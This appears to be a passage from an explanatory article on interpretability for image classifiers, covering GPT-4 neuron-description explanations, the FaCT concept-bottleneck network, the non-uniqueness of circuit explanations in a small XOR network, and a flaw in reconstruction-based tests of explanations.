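The neuron-based system did best on all three tests, which involve intervening on the classifier rather than judging whether an explanation sounds right. But the comparison favours it in two ways. Its explanations use MILAN's descriptions, so annotators could easily find the same words in the list, while the other systems used different words. Its explanations are also longer and often refer to large areas such as "the lower half", which may have led annotators to cover more of the image. A control that covered random areas of the same size would show how much the size of the covered area mattered.

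The second column shows that the explanations were incomplete. When only the cited parts were visible, the prediction still changed in 66% of cases.

Errors can enter at each step. Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that both the choice of neurons and the descriptions are sometimes wrong. When people compared GPT-4's texts with the lists they came from, 8% of the texts contained invented information and 44% left something out. The omissions are partly deliberate, because the prompt told GPT-4 to summarise and prioritise readability. For the watermark network, however, GPT-4 might drop the crucial detail, "lettering in the bottom-left corner", from a text about water and feathers.

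Such an explanation could also be faithful but still fail the evidence check. A neuron described as "volcanoes" may respond to any steep hill. If that neuron strongly influenced the "lakeside" prediction, the reader learns something true about the network from an explanation that mentions it, even if the picture shows no volcano.

### Scores that add up from concepts

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, go further and redesign the classifier so that its decision has to pass through a set of concepts. Partway through the network, a component called a sparse autoencoder rewrites the network's internal numbers as a combination of a few concepts, chosen from up to 16,384 that it has learned. The later layers receive only this rewritten version. They have no bias terms, and for any given input their combined effect is a single multiplication by a set of weights. The score for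 a class is therefore an exact sum:

class score = Σ_k (contribution of concept k)

The same property lets the network divide each concept's activation exactly among the pixels. A reader can see how much a "wheel" concept contributed to the class "school bus" and which part of the picture activated that concept.

Even when the contributions add up exactly to the score, some concepts may have received the wrong share. The weights depend on the input, so there can be several exact ways to divide a score. For example, if a score is the product of two concept values, 2 and 3, you can treat the 3 as a weight and credit the first concept with all 6 points, or treat the 2 as a weight and credit the second. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested the contributions by deleting concepts, starting with the largest contributors. Class scores and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered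 the deletions by two other measures of importance. In the earlier layers, a few concepts that were active in every image caused much of the drop, but ordering by contribution still did better than the other measures when the researchers left those concepts in place.

The redesign reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percentage points. In a study with 38 volunteers, people found the concepts easier to interpret than the individual channels of a similar network without the autoencoder. The researchers also used the concepts to examine a basketball picture that the network had labelled "volleyball". Concepts they interpreted as a ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes, which helps explain the error.

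The names of the concepts are less certain than the contributions, because a person or another program has to name each concept from the images that activate it. When the researchers used an automatic naming method, the best of its top three suggestions for the "limbs" concept was "flexible". They also note that some concepts have no clear meaning to people, so a faithful explanation may still be hard to understand.

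On the CUB bird photographs, FaCT lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy at the middle and late layers. Many of the concepts in an earlier layer represented backgrounds such as branches or water. If a FaCT network relied on a watermark, some concept would have to carry that information, and that concept's pixels should be in the corner of the photograph. Somebody would still have to look at the concept and recognise the watermark. A FaCT network explains only its own decisions, so an organisation that already uses a different bird classifier would have to replace that classifier with a FaCT network.

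### Why access to the internals is not enough

Several explanations may fit a network equally well, even with complete access to it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested two different algorithms for XOR and found perfect implementations of both inside the network. They also found many different sets of neurons that could account for its behaviour, and several valid interpretations of the same set.

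Some tests of explanations of internal states have a weakness similar to that of the three checks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a test that scores a written description of a network's internal state by how closely another model can reconstruct the state from it. The paper compares three versions of a description, which explain the state's role correctly, wrongly, or not at all. The test ranks them only by reconstruction, so it does not show which is which. Changing the state and observing the output would distinguish them, because only the correct explanation predicts what the network will do.
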